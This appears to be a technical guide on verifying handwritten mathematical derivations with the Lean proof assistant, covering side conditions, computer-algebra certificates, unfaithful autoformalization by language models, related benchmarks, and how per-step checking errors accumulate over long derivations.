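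A proof without side conditions can therefore depend on these conventions. For example, on The Lean Language Reference's page about the algebraic solver, `grind` proves 1/a + 1/(2a) = 3/(2a) without assuming that a is nonzero. The tactic treats a = 0 as a separate case, in which every term is 0. The theorem is correct in Lean, but on paper the equation has no meaning at a = 0. Whoever writes the theorem should include the conditions that the original formulas require, even if Lean can prove it without them.

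### When Lean finds no proof

When a tactic fails, the statement may be false, or it may be true but too hard for the tactic. It may also misstate the step, for example by omitting a premise. You usually can't tell which from the error message.

Feng, Pu and colleagues (2026) met this problem in *Theory-Scale Auto-Formalization of Logic for Computer Science*, when they used language-model agents to translate a logic textbook into Lean. One agent left out a side condition that the book gives only at the end of a long definition, and Lean accepted the incomplete definition. Later, an agent repeatedly failed to prove a theorem that depended on this definition and couldn't determine whether the proof was hard or the definition was wrong. Human experts had to find and restore the missing condition.

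Trying to prove the negation as well can separate these cases, but the checker has to negate the whole theorem, not just its conclusion. For the step "if x² = 4, then x = 2", the negation is "there is an x for which x² = 4 and x ≠ 2", and x = −2 proves it. Negating only the conclusion gives "if x² = 4, then x ≠ 2", which is also false, because x = 2 is a counterexample. A checker that tried this version would prove neither statement and leave the step undecided.

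A proof of the negation shows that the formal statement is false. Whether the written step is also wrong depends on the counterexample:

- At x = −2, the false equivalence in the running example fails for a value that the problem allows, so the writer has made a mistake.
- At f = 0, the oscillation step fails for a value that makes no sense in T = 1/f. The written step is fine, and the formal statement needs another premise.

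After adding a premise, the user should try again to prove both the statement and its negation. Feng and colleagues' system searches for a refutation of each statement or definition before attempting the proofs that depend on it. If it finds one, it repairs the source of the problem and repeats the dependent proofs. It also checks that the repair hasn't made the original claim stronger.

Lewis and Wu's `plausibility_check` uses Mathematica to search for counterexamples, which are values that satisfy all the premises but not the goal, and it fails if Mathematica finds any. Lean doesn't verify this search, but the user can use the values in a proof of the negation, as with −2 above, which the kernel then checks. Mathematica may miss counterexamples that exist only in Lean, such as x = 0 for the square-root step without its side condition, because the two systems treat undefined operations differently.

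Values in an error message can also mislead. The Lean Language Reference gives an example in which `grind` fails because the user has turned off its polynomial solver. The message includes y = 3 and y² = 6. These values come from the linear solver, which treats y and y² as unrelated, so they are not a counterexample. Substituting y = 3 into the original statement shows this, because y² is then 9, not 6.

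If both attempts fail, supplying an intermediate equation may help, and a computer algebra system can sometimes find one.

### Letting computer algebra find the proof

A **certificate** is extra information that makes a result easier to check. The two prime factors of a large number are a certificate that the number isn't prime, since anyone can multiply them. A computer algebra system can search for a certificate by any method, including one that nobody has proved correct, because Lean checks the certificate.

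Lewis and Wu's main example is x² − 2x + 1 ≥ 0, which Irving later reported that `grind` failed to prove. Lean sends the polynomial to Mathematica, which factors it as (x − 1)². `ring` then proves that the two expressions are equal, and a Mathlib theorem that squares are never negative completes the proof. If Mathematica returned a wrong factorization, `ring` would fail, so Lean would not accept a false theorem. The same method handles x¹⁰ − y¹⁰, which has four factors.

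For linear inequalities, the certificate is a list of numbers by which to multiply the inequalities before adding them. `linarith` normally finds these numbers with its own search, but it can accept them from another program. Lewis and Wu wrote a replacement search that uses Mathematica, in 20 lines of Lean code. It succeeded on every `linarith` test case but was slightly slower on small problems because Lean and Mathematica had to communicate.

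Equations with premises need polynomials as multipliers. An exercise in the tutorial *Basics of polyrith* asks for a proof that (x + y)² = 20 if x − y = 4 and xy = 1. To find a certificate, move everything to one side and name the results:

- p = x − y − 4 and q = xy − 1, which are both zero by the premises
- g = (x + y)² − 20, which has to be zero for the goal to hold

The task is to write g as a multiple of p plus a multiple of q. If that is possible, g is zero whenever p and q are.

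1. Dividing g by p gives g = (x + 3y + 4)p + 4(y² + 4y − 1).
2. The remainder isn't zero, but it is a combination of the premises, because y² + 4y − 1 = q − yp.
3. Substituting this into the first equation gives g = (x − y + 4)p + 4q.

A Gröbner basis calculation finds combinations like the one in the second step systematically. Lean needs only the multipliers from the last line:

```lean
example (x y : ℝ) (h₁ : x - y = 4) (h₂ : x * y = 1) :
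    (x + y) ^ 2 = 20 := by
  linear_combination (x - y + 4) * h₁ + 4 * h₂
```

The `linear_combination` tactic multiplies the premises by the given expressions, adds the results and uses `ring` to check that the sum matches the goal. If the last multiplier were 3 instead of 4, xy − 1 would be left over and the proof would fail.

The `polyrith` tactic once found these multipliers automatically. Lewis (2022) announced it as a tactic that suggests its own replacement. It sent the equations to SageMath, a free computer algebra system, on an outside server and turned the answer into a `linear_combination` line that the user kept in the proof. Mathlib no longer supports `polyrith` because that server has shut down. Finished proofs don't depend on the server because they contain the `linear_combination` line instead of the call to SageMath. The current substitute, `grobner`, can prove many of the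 same goals but doesn't suggest a `linear_combination` line.

Newer links use other programs. *Automated Tactics for Polynomial Reasoning in Lean 4* (Shen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes tactics that let the user choose between SageMath and SymPy. The tactics can also prove that no suitable multipliers exist, but this doesn't refute the step, just as a nonzero remainder in SymPy doesn't. If the goal itself has no certificate, they can look for a power of it that does, such as x² when the premise is x² = 0 and the goal is x = 0. Even this can fail over the real numbers, where x² + y² = 0 implies x = 0 but no power of x is a multiple of x² + y². A certificate made only of polynomial multipliers can't prove this implication, because it would also prove it over the complex numbers, where x = 1 and y = i is a counterexample.

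Lean does not check every result it gets from another program. *DSLean* (Rowney, Ahuja and colleagues, 2026) presents a general framework for connecting Lean to other software. Its `lean_m2` tactic gets certificates for polynomial equations from Macaulay2, a computer algebra system for research in algebra, but its `desolve` tactic relies on SageMath to solve differential equations correctly.

Sometimes the certificate is too large for Lean to check. Wang (2026), in *Do better than `grind`/`grobner`*, used SageMath to find multipliers for a problem that `grind` couldn't solve, but they took up several hundred kilobytes, and Lean ran out of stack memory checking them. Ballard, Leykin and colleagues, in *A Macaulay2-Lean interface for proofs in Lean*, tried the same problem. Macaulay2 found multipliers within seconds, but the largest had 16,024 terms, and Lean couldn't prove the resulting identity.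 The team had not yet found an example that their tactic could solve and `grind` could not. Certificates for ordinary handwritten algebra are usually much shorter, and splitting a long step can shorten them further.

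## How automatic translation into Lean changes a step's meaning

Lean can check whether a certificate proves the theorem, but not whether the theorem matches the written step. A theorem written by a language model may differ from the step by a single number, type or premise.

Cornish and colleagues sort unfaithful translations by their effect on the verdict:

- **Silent correction:** the written step is wrong, but the Lean statement is true. The error disappears.
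- **Error induction:** the written step is correct, but the Lean statement is false. The result is a false alarm.
- **Semantic drift:** the Lean statement means something else but happens to be true or false exactly when the written step is.

An extreme example of drift is a translator that turns every correct step into 0 = 0 and every wrong step into 0 = 1. Every verdict would be right, but none of the original mathematics would remain. Drift matters in a derivation even when the verdict is right, because later steps rely on the original claim and Lean has proved a different one.

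### How a statement changes

| Change | Written step | Lean statement | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repaired error | 2 × 54 = 118 | 2 × 54 = 108 | Silent correction |
| Wrong number type | 1/2 + 1/2 = 1 | The same formula with whole-number division, so 0 + 0 = 1 | Error induction |
| Dropped premise | If a, b and c are the roots of x³ + 3x − 1, then a³ + b³ + c³ = 3 | If abc = 1, then a³ + b³ + c³ = 3 | Error induction |
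| Added premise | Change = amount paid + total cost | If change = amount paid + total cost, then change = amount paid + total cost | Silent correction |
| Contradictory premises | If 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51 | The same claim for a natural number x | Silent correction |
| Altered quantifier | The problem's conditions give 2a + 2b + 3c = 32 | Some numbers a, b and c satisfy this equation and two others | Silent correction |
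| Weaker conclusion | The segment is 12 units long (it is 13) | 12 = 12 | Silent correction |
| Stronger conclusion | 2 is a solution of x² = 4 | If x² = 4, then x = 2 | Error induction |

The examples with 1/2 + 1/2 and x² = 4 are invented. The others come from translations that Cornish and colleagues collected.

Adding a premise or dropping part of the conclusion makes a theorem easier to prove, so it tends to hide errors. Dropping a premise or strengthening the conclusion makes the theorem harder to prove and tends to cause false alarms. In the third row, for example, the roots of x³ + 3x − 1 add up to 0, and each satisfies a³ = 1 − 3a, so their cubes add up to 3. Herald, a model built to translate into Lean, kept only the premise that the product of the roots is 1. The numbers 1, −1 and −1 also have that product, but their cubes add up to −1, so the prover refuted the translated statement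 even though the original step was correct.

A wrong number type can hide an error as well as create one. One altered step equated 1/(n² + 5n + 4) with 1/((n + 2)(n + 3)), although (n + 2)(n + 3) is n² + 5n + 6. The general-purpose model Qwen Plus declared n a natural number. Lean's whole-number division then makes both fractions 0 for every n, so the false equation can be proved.

The type of x also matters in the example with 3ˣ = 5. Since 3ˣ⁺² is 9 times 3ˣ, the correct value is 45, but the altered step has 51. Over the real numbers, the premise holds for x ≈ 1.465, and the conclusion is false. But Kimina, another specialized translator, declared x a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, because 3¹ is 3 and 3² is 9. Since anything follows from an impossible premise, Lean can prove the theorem with 51 or any other number as the value. When Kimina translated the original step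 with 45, it correctly declared x a real number.

Translation can also introduce contradictory premises without changing any types. To the false claim 1000 − 2 = 686, Kimina added two rates, 5 and 10, and an equation that implies 15,000 = 10,290. The prover derived a contradiction from these premises and used it to prove the false claim.

The original step in the row about change, "change = amount paid − total cost", is a definition, so a translator has to take it from the context. When the minus sign was changed to a plus, Claude Opus 4.7 listed the false equation as a premise and repeated it as the conclusion, a form in which Lean would accept any equation.

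In the row on the altered quantifier, a, b and c are the logarithms of x, y and z, and the problem's conditions give three equations for them. The third equation should have had 30 on its right side. Qwen Plus's translation left out x, y and z and stated only that some numbers a, b and c satisfy the three equations. Such numbers exist whatever the right sides are.

### A benchmark built from deliberate errors

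FaithformBench, a benchmark by Cornish and colleagues, measures silent correction and error induction without anyone having to read the Lean statements. It starts from 12,784 steps of ProcessBench solutions that human experts had found free of errors. The problems range from grade-school arithmetic to olympiad problems. GPT 5.2 rewrote each step to make it false, changing as little as possible. The prompt asked for plausible slips, such as a wrong sign or a dropped coefficient.

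On average, three language models judged 97.8% of the rewritten steps to be false. Human reviewers checked 219 of these steps and agreed with GPT 5.2 on 95.9% of them. Excluding every rewritten step that a model had judged still true changed none of the main scores by more than 0.01.

Each pair then goes through the same process:

1. The translator turns the correct step and the false step into two Lean theorems without proofs.
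2. Lean compiles each theorem, which shows whether it is well formed.
3. DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a model that writes Lean proofs, gets two attempts to prove each theorem or its negation.

Four rates summarize the results:

- The **false negative rate** is the share of correct steps whose translation the prover refuted. It measures error induction.
- The **false positive rate** is the share of false steps whose translation the prover proved. It measures silent correction.
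- The **failure rate** is the share of all steps, correct and false, for which the translator produced no valid Lean.
- The **unfaithfulness lower bound** is the share of all steps with any of these faults. It equals half the false negative rate, plus half the false positive rate, plus the failure rate.

Suppose a translator handles 100 pairs, each with one correct and one false step. The prover refutes 5 of the correct steps and proves 20 of the false ones, and the translator produces no valid Lean for 10 of the 200 steps. The false negative rate is 5%, the false positive rate is 20% and the failure rate is 5%. The first two rates each apply to half the steps, so the lower bound is 2.5% + 10% + 5% = 17.5%, or 35 of the 200 steps.

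### Which translators correct errors

Cornish and colleagues tested four specialized translators with 7 or 8 billion parameters (Goedel, StepFun, Kimina and Herald) and four much larger general models (Claude Opus 4.7, GPT 5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen Plus).

Of the four specialized translators, Goedel did best on correct steps, with the lowest false negative rate and the only failure rate below 10% on the three harder datasets. It also had the highest false positive rate, especially on those datasets, because it corrected wrong steps most often. All four had high false positive rates on the grade-school problems. Goedel still had the lowest overall bound of the four, followed by StepFun and then, by a wider gap, Kimina and Herald. Someone choosing among them by overall bound would therefore pick the one most likely to correct a wrong step during translation.

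Goedel's false positive rate may be high partly because of how the rate is calculated. The denominator includes steps for which the translator produced no valid Lean or the prover reached no verdict, so a translator that often fails can't have a high rate. Herald, Kimina and StepFun left many more pairs without a clear result than Goedel did. Dividing by the number of settled cases would give a fairer comparison of how often each translator corrects an error that it manages to translate.

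The four general models also failed less often than most of the specialized translators, yet all of them silently corrected fewer errors, so that explanation doesn't work for them. Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had a lower overall bound than Goedel on every dataset, mainly because of their lower false positive rates. Opus had the largest number of correct steps proved, and Gemini had the largest number of false steps refuted.

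The instructions may account for some of this advantage. The prompt for the general models included an instruction not to correct mathematical errors and an example in which the false sum 5000 + 4000 + 8000 = 14365 was translated into Lean unchanged. Cornish and colleagues report no such instruction for the specialized translators. They attribute those translators' corrections to training, since developers train such models to produce provable Lean statements. Such training does little to reward the faithful translation of a false statement.

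In a second test, a simple program altered the steps by changing the last number and swapping an operator. The prover then proved more of Goedel's translations than it had with the errors GPT 5.2 wrote, by about 11 percentage points on MATH and OlympiadBench and about 9 on Omni-MATH. Cornish and colleagues think cruder errors are easier for a strong model to notice and repair. The program also sometimes produced a true statement, for example by changing "17 is odd" to "13 is odd", which would raise the rate for a faithful translator too. But the other three translators' rates rose by at most 5 points and in one case fell, so true statements probably explain only part of Goedel's increase.

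### Why the rate is a lower bound

The benchmark counts a fault only when the prover finds a proof of the wrong kind or the translator produces no valid Lean. If the prover can prove neither a statement nor its negation, the case counts toward the total but not as a fault. A stronger prover could therefore raise the bound for a given set of translations, but not lower it.

The benchmark also misses semantic drift when the original step is correct. GPT 5.2 translated "the segment is 12 units long" as 12 = 12, which counted as a silent correction because the correct length was 13. If it had translated the correct step as 13 = 13, the benchmark would have recorded a success, even though that translation also leaves out the segment. A high unfaithfulness score is therefore strong evidence that a translator is unfaithful, but a low score is only weak evidence that it is faithful.

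The bound also assumes that the steps are correctly labeled as true or false. The 2.2% of altered steps that may still be true could raise a false positive rate slightly, but not enough to change the comparison between models.

### Students' mistakes and the demand for valid code

GPT 5.2 wrote the errors in FaithformBench deliberately, whereas *LeanSide* (Guo, Kothari and colleagues, 2026) studied errors made by students in an advanced undergraduate linear algebra course. The LeanSide system accepts typed or handwritten proofs in ordinary language. Language models split a proof into small steps, write a Lean statement for each one and try to prove it. Another model then describes each Lean statement in words next to the student's own, with a green mark if Lean has verified the statement.

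In 23 study sessions, students submitted 137 proofs. Experts, including the course instructor, compared the steps with their translations and found unfaithful translations for 18 of 1,038 correct steps (about 2%) and 22 of 117 incorrect steps (about 19%). The translator was about 11 times as likely to change the meaning of an incorrect step as of a correct one. Over all 1,155 steps, about 96.5% of translations were faithful, but the rate was this high only because most steps were correct.

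Twelve of the 40 unfaithful translations arose because the Lean statement had to compile. Suppose x and y are columns of n numbers. Their scalar product is xᵀy, where the transpose sign ᵀ turns the first column into a row. A student who forgets the transpose writes xy, a product of two columns, which isn't defined when n is greater than 1. The Lean statement then fails to compile because the dimensions don't fit, and LeanSide passes the error message back to the model for another attempt. The easiest way to make the statement compile is to add the missing transpose, although the model was instructed to preserve the student's meaning even when it was incorrect. Lean may then prove a step that the student got wrong.

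This pressure exists only for errors that make a formula ill-formed. Lean compiles 2 × 54 = 118, even though it is false, because both sides are numbers. StepFun's change to 108 must therefore have had another cause, such as its training.

A checker should therefore record compilation errors separately. If the dimensions in a student's formula don't match, that may be the mistake the checker is meant to find, and repairing the formula would hide it. But the translator may also have caused the mismatch. When a student wrote P = UΣV without giving the sizes of the matrices, LeanSide could treat U, Σ and V as real numbers and reject a correct step. A program can keep the first version of the statement, allow repairs to syntax only, and show any change to a formula or type to the person who wrote the step.

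The other common cause was vagueness. When a step was ambiguous, trivial or not really a mathematical claim, the translator often produced a stronger claim than the student had intended. Some students found this useful because they could see from the stronger claim how to make a loose idea precise, but it was still wrong as a check of what they had written.

Dividing the work between models limits some of these faults. LeanSide writes all its Lean statements before it tries to prove any of them, so the prover can't change a statement to make it easier. The statements still have to compile, though, and this requirement caused the transpose repairs. One wrong step also passed because LeanSide had classified it as a repetition of a known fact, and it doesn't verify those.

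### Restoring the expected proof

A translator given a whole solution has more context from which to infer what a faulty line should have been. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Proof Autoformalization in Lean 4*, Gui, Yang and Shi (2026) gave seven models complete theorems and proofs from miniF2F, a collection of competition and course problems, and from MATH. In 2,637 tests, they changed one number or symbol, or removed the reason for one step. For example, a proof that goes from 2x + 3 = 17 to 2x = 14 might be changed to give 2x = 16 instead. A faithful translation would keep 2x = 16, even though Lean could not prove it.

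When a number in the proof was changed, Gemini 3.1 Pro and four theorem-proving models that Gui and colleagues had adapted for translation kept the change in fewer than 6% of their outputs. The two systems designed to translate proofs did better. Among outputs that clearly had either the new or the original content, ProofBridge kept changes to numbers and symbols in the proof 42% of the time and ProofFlow 26%. In one solution, the altered line rewrote 4 as 5², and ProofBridge changed the 5² back to 2².

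Models followed changes to the theorem more often than changes to its proof. On miniF2F, ProofBridge followed 79% of the clear cases when the changed number was in the theorem, compared with 39% when it was in the proof. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 23% and 4%. A wrong number in the middle of a proof conflicts with the lines around it, and restoring the original number makes the proof consistent again. Errors in derivations are usually in the middle too, so it is safer to translate each step with only its premises than to give the translator the complete solution. The translator still needs the variable declarations, or it will guess the variables' types.

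Gemini did much worse here than in FaithformBench, where it had more false steps refuted than any other model. The difference in tasks probably explains much of this. Gui and colleagues' prompts asked for a Lean proof that compiles, and a proof can't compile if it claims to derive a false line. FaithformBench asked only for the statement, with `sorry` in place of a proof, and told the model to keep errors. Gui and colleagues also suspect that Gemini was recalling or solving the original problems, because it usually restored the original even when the change was in the theorem.

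When Gui and colleagues removed the reason for a step but kept its conclusion, most models supplied their own reason, doing so in 57 to 86% of the clear cases on miniF2F. Gui and colleagues count this as unfaithful because it hides a gap in the writer's argument. It is less serious if the goal is only to check that the conclusion follows from the premises, because any proof of the same statement shows that it does.

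Rewording a correct solution also affected the translations. With the original wording, 1.2% of DeepSeek-Prover-V2's translations of miniF2F problems compiled and matched both the theorem and the proof. After one model paraphrased the solutions, 12.7% did. ProofBridge's rate fell from 21.3% to 17.6% under two of the four paraphrases. ProofBridge was ahead of Gemini on the original wording but behind it on all four paraphrases, so a ranking based on one style of writing may not hold for another. To check a single step, a user can compare translations of two wordings. If they differ, at least one may have changed the step's meaning, but matching translations may both have corrected the same error in the step.

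### Translating the statement back

An author who doesn't know Lean can still check a translation if a model turns the Lean statement back into ordinary language. The model should not be given the original step, because it might copy the author's words instead of describing the Lean statement. LeanSide gives its model only the Lean code and any error message.

Using these descriptions, students agreed with the experts on 87% of the faithful steps and 83% of the unfaithful ones. In 11 rounds of revision, a student found a mistake by noticing that LeanSide's version differed from the one on the page. When a translation corrects an error, seeing the corrected version helps the author notice the error, which a green mark alone would hide.

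The green marks were also the main weakness. Students looked first at the steps with error messages, and in three cases they missed an unfaithful translation, usually because the step was green, and made unproductive revisions as a result. LeanSide asks students to confirm the meaning of every step before they submit, but most did so only after removing all the error messages. By then, a mistranslated early step could have caused false error messages on later steps. Guo and colleagues considered asking for confirmation before showing any verdict, but expected this to become tedious, since even a faithful description rarely uses the student's own words.

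The description can be wrong. Of the 40 unfaithful cases, three involved errors in both directions of translation, and one arose only in the translation back. A description can also leave out an important detail. "If 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51" reads the same whether x is real or natural, so the description needs to state the type of every variable and list every premise, including any that the author never wrote. A program can help by comparing the numbers in the step with those in the Lean statement, which would have caught the change from 118 to 108 but not the change of type.

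### Testing the premises

A checker can look for contradictory premises by replacing the conclusion with `False`, a statement that is never true. If Lean proves the new theorem, the premises can't all hold. This proof exposes the example with 3ˣ = 5:

```lean
example (x : ℕ) (h : 3 ^ x = 5) : False := by
  cases x with
  | zero => simp at h
  | succ n =>
    rw [pow_succ] at h
    omega
```

The proof treats x = 0 separately because 3⁰ is 1. Otherwise x is n + 1 for some natural number n, so the left side is a multiple of 3 and can't equal 5. `omega` is a tactic for linear arithmetic with whole numbers.

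To show that the premises are compatible, the checker has to find values that satisfy all of them, such as x = log 5/log 3 when x is real. If Lean proves neither a contradiction nor the existence of such values, we don't know whether the premises are compatible, and the checker should leave its verdict on the step open.

Theorems with impossible premises appear even in the benchmarks researchers use to test provers. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* describes an automated audit of five widely used Lean benchmarks and their offshoots. The audit found 398 mechanically confirmed faults, including impossible premises, statements with counterexamples and unsound axioms.

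Contradictory premises can come from the original derivation as well as from the translation. In a proof by contradiction, the writer assumes something false on purpose. A derivation may also contain an earlier mistake. If one line has 2x = 14 and a later one has x = 8, a step that uses both has contradictory premises, and Lean can prove any conclusion from them. The checker should then find where the contradiction began instead of reporting "holds".

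Compatible premises can still be wrong. The false equation about change passes this test because some amounts satisfy it. To catch it, a program has to trace each premise to the problem statement or an earlier line and check that the conclusion isn't among the premises.

### Planting known errors

Before relying on a translator, a user can apply FaithformBench's method on a smaller scale by taking steps known to be correct, changing a sign or a number in each, and running both versions through the whole checker. If Lean proves many of the altered steps, then its proof of the real derivation is weak evidence that the derivation is correct. The planted errors should resemble the ones the user expects, because Goedel's results depended on how the errors were made.

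Someone must confirm that each altered step is false. For example, changing x² = 4 to x² = 9 in "if x² = 4, then x is not 0" leaves the step true, so a Lean proof of it would be correct.

Planted errors can be used to estimate how often the translator changes a step's meaning, but not to tell whether it has changed the meaning of a particular step. For example, Kimina gave x one type when it translated the correct version of 3ˣ = 5 and another when it translated the altered version. A user who had seen only one of these translations could not have inferred the other.

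### Comparing with a reference

If an expert has already written a faithful Lean statement, a program can test whether a new translation is equivalent to it by trying to prove each from the other. *Reliable Evaluation and Benchmarks for Statement Autoformalization* (Poiroux, Weiss and colleagues) introduces BEq+, an automated measure of this equivalence that correlates strongly with human judgment. The paper also provides 3,752 annotated examples for testing such measures.

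An equivalence test has to use a weak prover. Any two theorems imply each other, so a strong prover can show that they are equivalent by proving each one without using the other. By that standard, 12 = 12 is equivalent to every correct statement about the length of a segment. The test therefore needs to allow only short, routine proofs, but it will then reject some correct translations whose equivalence is harder to prove.

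The reference may also be wrong. In *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (2025), Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh checked all 488 miniF2F problems against their Lean versions. They found mismatches in more than half and corrected over 300 Lean statements. Some had dropped part of the problem, added a helpful assumption or covered only nonnegative real numbers instead of all real numbers. Sixteen problems had unprovable Lean statements, for reasons such as missing brackets.

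*Ground False* reports that the share of unfaithful references in six other benchmarks ranges from 4.8% to 60.0%. An equivalence test that uses an unfaithful reference can reject a faithful translation and accept one that contains the same mistake as the reference.

Most derivations have no reference Lean statements, so this method is mainly useful for choosing a translator. Having an expert write one for every step would leave little to translate automatically.

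### Asking another model to judge

When there is no reference translation, a language model can compare a step with its translation directly. Gui and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash this way. A second model gave the same verdict on 88.5% of the theorems and 84.5% of the proofs in a sample of 200, and a manual check agreed with 94 of 100 theorem verdicts and 90 of 100 proof verdicts. That is accurate enough to compare translators, but the model would probably misjudge one or two steps in a 20-step derivation.

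A judge becomes much less reliable when a program keeps producing translations until one passes. Ospanov and colleagues tested a judge in which the Lean statement is translated back into words and a model then decides whether the result is equivalent to the original wording. They used miniF2F's 244 test problems, allowing either one attempt or up to 128 attempts per problem, and also had people assess the translations.

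| Translator | Attempts | Judge accepted | People accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Herald | 1 | 49.6% | 55.3% |
| Herald | 128 | 97.5% | 62.7% |
| Kimina | 1 | 58.6% | 88.1% |
| Kimina | 128 | 98.4% | 90.6% |

The judge was stricter than the human reviewers when there was only one attempt at each translation. With 128 attempts, it accepted almost everything, while the share that people accepted rose by only 7 percentage points for Herald and 3 for Kimina. Repeated attempts give a judge more chances to accept a bad translation. If it wrongly accepts 5% of bad translations and its errors are independent, it will accept at least one of 128 bad translations more than 99% of the time.

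The same thing can happen to any automatic test used to decide when a translator may stop, such as whether the statement compiles or whether Lean can prove it. A checker can limit this effect by fixing a small number of attempts in advance, recording how many it used, and giving the final translation to a judge that played no part in selecting it.

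## Combining verdicts over long derivations, and what it costs

A checker that is right about almost every step can still be wrong about most long derivations, because a single false alarm or missed error can make the overall verdict wrong. How much this matters depends on the rule for combining the step verdicts.

### From steps to a whole derivation

The strict rule comes from logic: a result follows from the given facts if every step it depends on holds. To apply it, a program starts at the result and traces the dependency graph back to the problem statement. It can ignore any step that this search doesn't reach, such as an abandoned attempt. The remaining steps settle the verdict:

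- If any of them fails, the derivation fails, even if its final answer happens to be right.
- If none fails but some are undecided, the derivation is undecided, and the checker should list those steps.
- If they all hold, the result holds under the side conditions collected along the way.

A single one-way step makes the whole chain one-way, as in the square-root example. A step that correctly uses a wrong earlier line is still a valid implication, so the checker should report the earlier line as the error and mark the later one as depending on it.

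### How small error rates add up

If a check wrongly rejects 2% of correct steps and its mistakes are independent, a correct 50-step derivation raises no false alarm with probability 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%. The strict rule therefore rejects about 64% of correct derivations of this length. Getting that below 5% would require a false-alarm rate of about 0.1% per step.

In practice, checking errors are often not independent. If a translator gives a variable the wrong type, every step that uses the variable may fail. False alarms are then concentrated in fewer derivations than they would be if the errors were independent.

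The value of a flag also depends on how often the writer makes mistakes. Suppose the same check catches 80% of wrong steps, and apply it to 1,000 steps from a careless writer and 1,000 from a careful one:

| | Careless writer | Careful writer |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong steps | 50 | 5 |
| Wrong steps flagged | 40 | 4 |
| Correct steps flagged | 19 | about 20 |
| Share of flags that are right | 68% | 17% |
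| Steps passed | 941 | about 976 |
| Wrong steps among those passed | 10 | 1 |

When the same check is run on both writers' work, 40 of the 59 flags are right for the careless writer, but most are false alarms for the careful one.

Missed errors accumulate too. About 1.1% of the careless writer's passed steps (10 in 941) are wrong. If errors are independent, a 20-step derivation in which every step passes has about an 81% chance of being error-free. For 50 steps, the chance is about 59%.

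### Learning how much a verdict is worth

The strict rule works badly when many correct steps get no proof. Liu, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Safe*, replaced it with a rule learned from examples. Their system, also called Safe, splits a language model's solution into steps, and GPT-4o writes a Lean statement for each step that needs one. DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 then gets up to 16 attempts to prove each statement. Every step ends with one of four outcomes:

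1. The step needs no verification, for example because it only repeats something.
2. GPT-4o produced no valid Lean statement.
3. The prover proved the statement.
4. The prover found no proof.

Safe never tries to prove the negation, so a wrong step gets the same outcome as a correct one that the prover couldn't prove.

Liu and colleagues measured how often each outcome occurs by running the system on solutions that Llama 3.1 wrote to 500 problems from the MATH dataset. Of the 43,652 steps in these solutions, 30,809 became valid Lean statements. That is 70.6%, though the paper reports 72.2%. The statements form FormalStep, a benchmark for provers. The prover proved 25,017 of them, or 81.2%, and GPT-4o-mini rated 80.9% of all the statements as well aligned with the original steps. If alignment was equally common among the proved statements, fewer than half of the 43,652 steps had a well-aligned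 statement that was proved.

In Liu and colleagues' results, whether a step was proved only weakly predicted whether the solution was correct. Proved steps belonged to solutions with the right answer 56.7% of the time, compared with 40.4% for unproved steps. The gap is small partly because a wrong solution usually contains many correct steps. By the same figures, about 14% of the translated steps in correct solutions had no proof, compared with about 24% in wrong ones. If those failures were independent, a rule that rejected every solution with an unproved step would be useless, because it would reject 78% of correct solutions with ten translated steps.

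Safe instead passes only the sequence of outcomes, not the mathematics, to an LSTM, a small neural network that processes a sequence in order. The LSTM returns a score between 0 and 1. Liu and colleagues trained it on solutions labeled by whether their final answers were right, and about 2,000 solutions were generally enough. Safe then takes a weighted product of this score and the score from a process reward model. Lean tests whether the steps so far are right, while the process reward model estimates whether they are likely to lead to the right answer.

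Liu and colleagues used the combined score to pick one of five solutions to each of 500 MATH problems. These are the percentages of problems for which the selected solution was correct:

| Model that wrote the solutions | Majority vote | Process reward model | Lean outcomes alone | Two informal scorers | Safe | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50.5 | 58.1 | 55.1 | 59.6 | 60.0 | 70.8 |
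| Llama 3 8B | 24.8 | 34.7 | 33.0 | 35.6 | 36.3 | 48.9 |
| GPT-4o | 78.9 | 79.8 | 78.9 | 79.8 | 80.4 | 87.8 |
| DeepSeek-Math 7B | 39.3 | 49.7 | 48.2 | 50.1 | 52.4 | 62.6 |

For Llama 3.1, adding Lean to the process reward model raised accuracy from 58.1% to 60.0%, a gain of about ten problems. But combining the process reward model with a second scorer that doesn't use Lean gave 59.6%, so most of the gain may come from combining two scorers, whether or not one uses Lean. Safe beat the pair without Lean by more than one percentage point only for DeepSeek-Math.

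### Which Lean results to count

A learned score can be useful even when individual verdicts are unreliable, but it can't identify which step is wrong. In *FaithSieve*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) tried to make each verdict reliable enough to use on its own. Their system counts a Lean result only if the claim is local, meaning that it covers a single inference in the written proof, and the Lean statement is faithful to that claim. Locality matters because if a writer goes from a to b and then from b to c, a strong prover may prove c directly from a and miss an error in b.

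FaithSieve looks for the first wrong step in a proof, as follows:

1. A language model splits the proof into small inferences and records which assumptions and goal apply before and after each one.
2. The model rates how suspicious each inference is. Only the most suspicious ones and a few before them go on to closer checks.
3. SymPy checks claims that contain only numbers.
4. For other claims, the model writes a Lean statement and scores its faithfulness. If the score is too low, the model revises the statement.
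5. An agent tries to prove the statement if the inference looks right, or its negation if the inference looks wrong. It has ten minutes, and running out of time leaves the claim undecided.
6. FaithSieve reports the earliest step with reliable evidence against it. If there is none, the model weighs all the evidence and gives the verdict.

The faithfulness score is √(P × C) × H, where P and C measure how well the Lean statement preserves the premises and the conclusion, and H is an overall rating that covers things like the direction of an implication. Each lies between 0 and 1. If P is 1, C is 0.25 and H is 0.8, the score is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, so perfect premises can't make up for a changed conclusion.

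Wang and colleagues tested the system on 350 olympiad-style proofs in algebra and number theory. GPT-4o had written the proofs, and mathematics PhD students had marked the first error in each. The table gives the percentage of proofs for which each version found exactly the right step or correctly reported no error:

| Version | With GPT-5.4 | With Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Model reads the whole proof once | 72.3 | 53.7 |
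| Small inferences, no formal checks | 73.4 | 71.1 |
| Formal checks without small inferences | 60.9 | 62.3 |
| Formal checks with the faithfulness test relaxed | 70.9 | 70.9 |
| Full FaithSieve | 81.4 | 74.0 |

With GPT-5.4, adding Lean without either safeguard gave worse results than having the model read the proof once. With the smaller Qwen model, splitting the proof accounted for most of the improvement, and the formal checks added only about 3 points.

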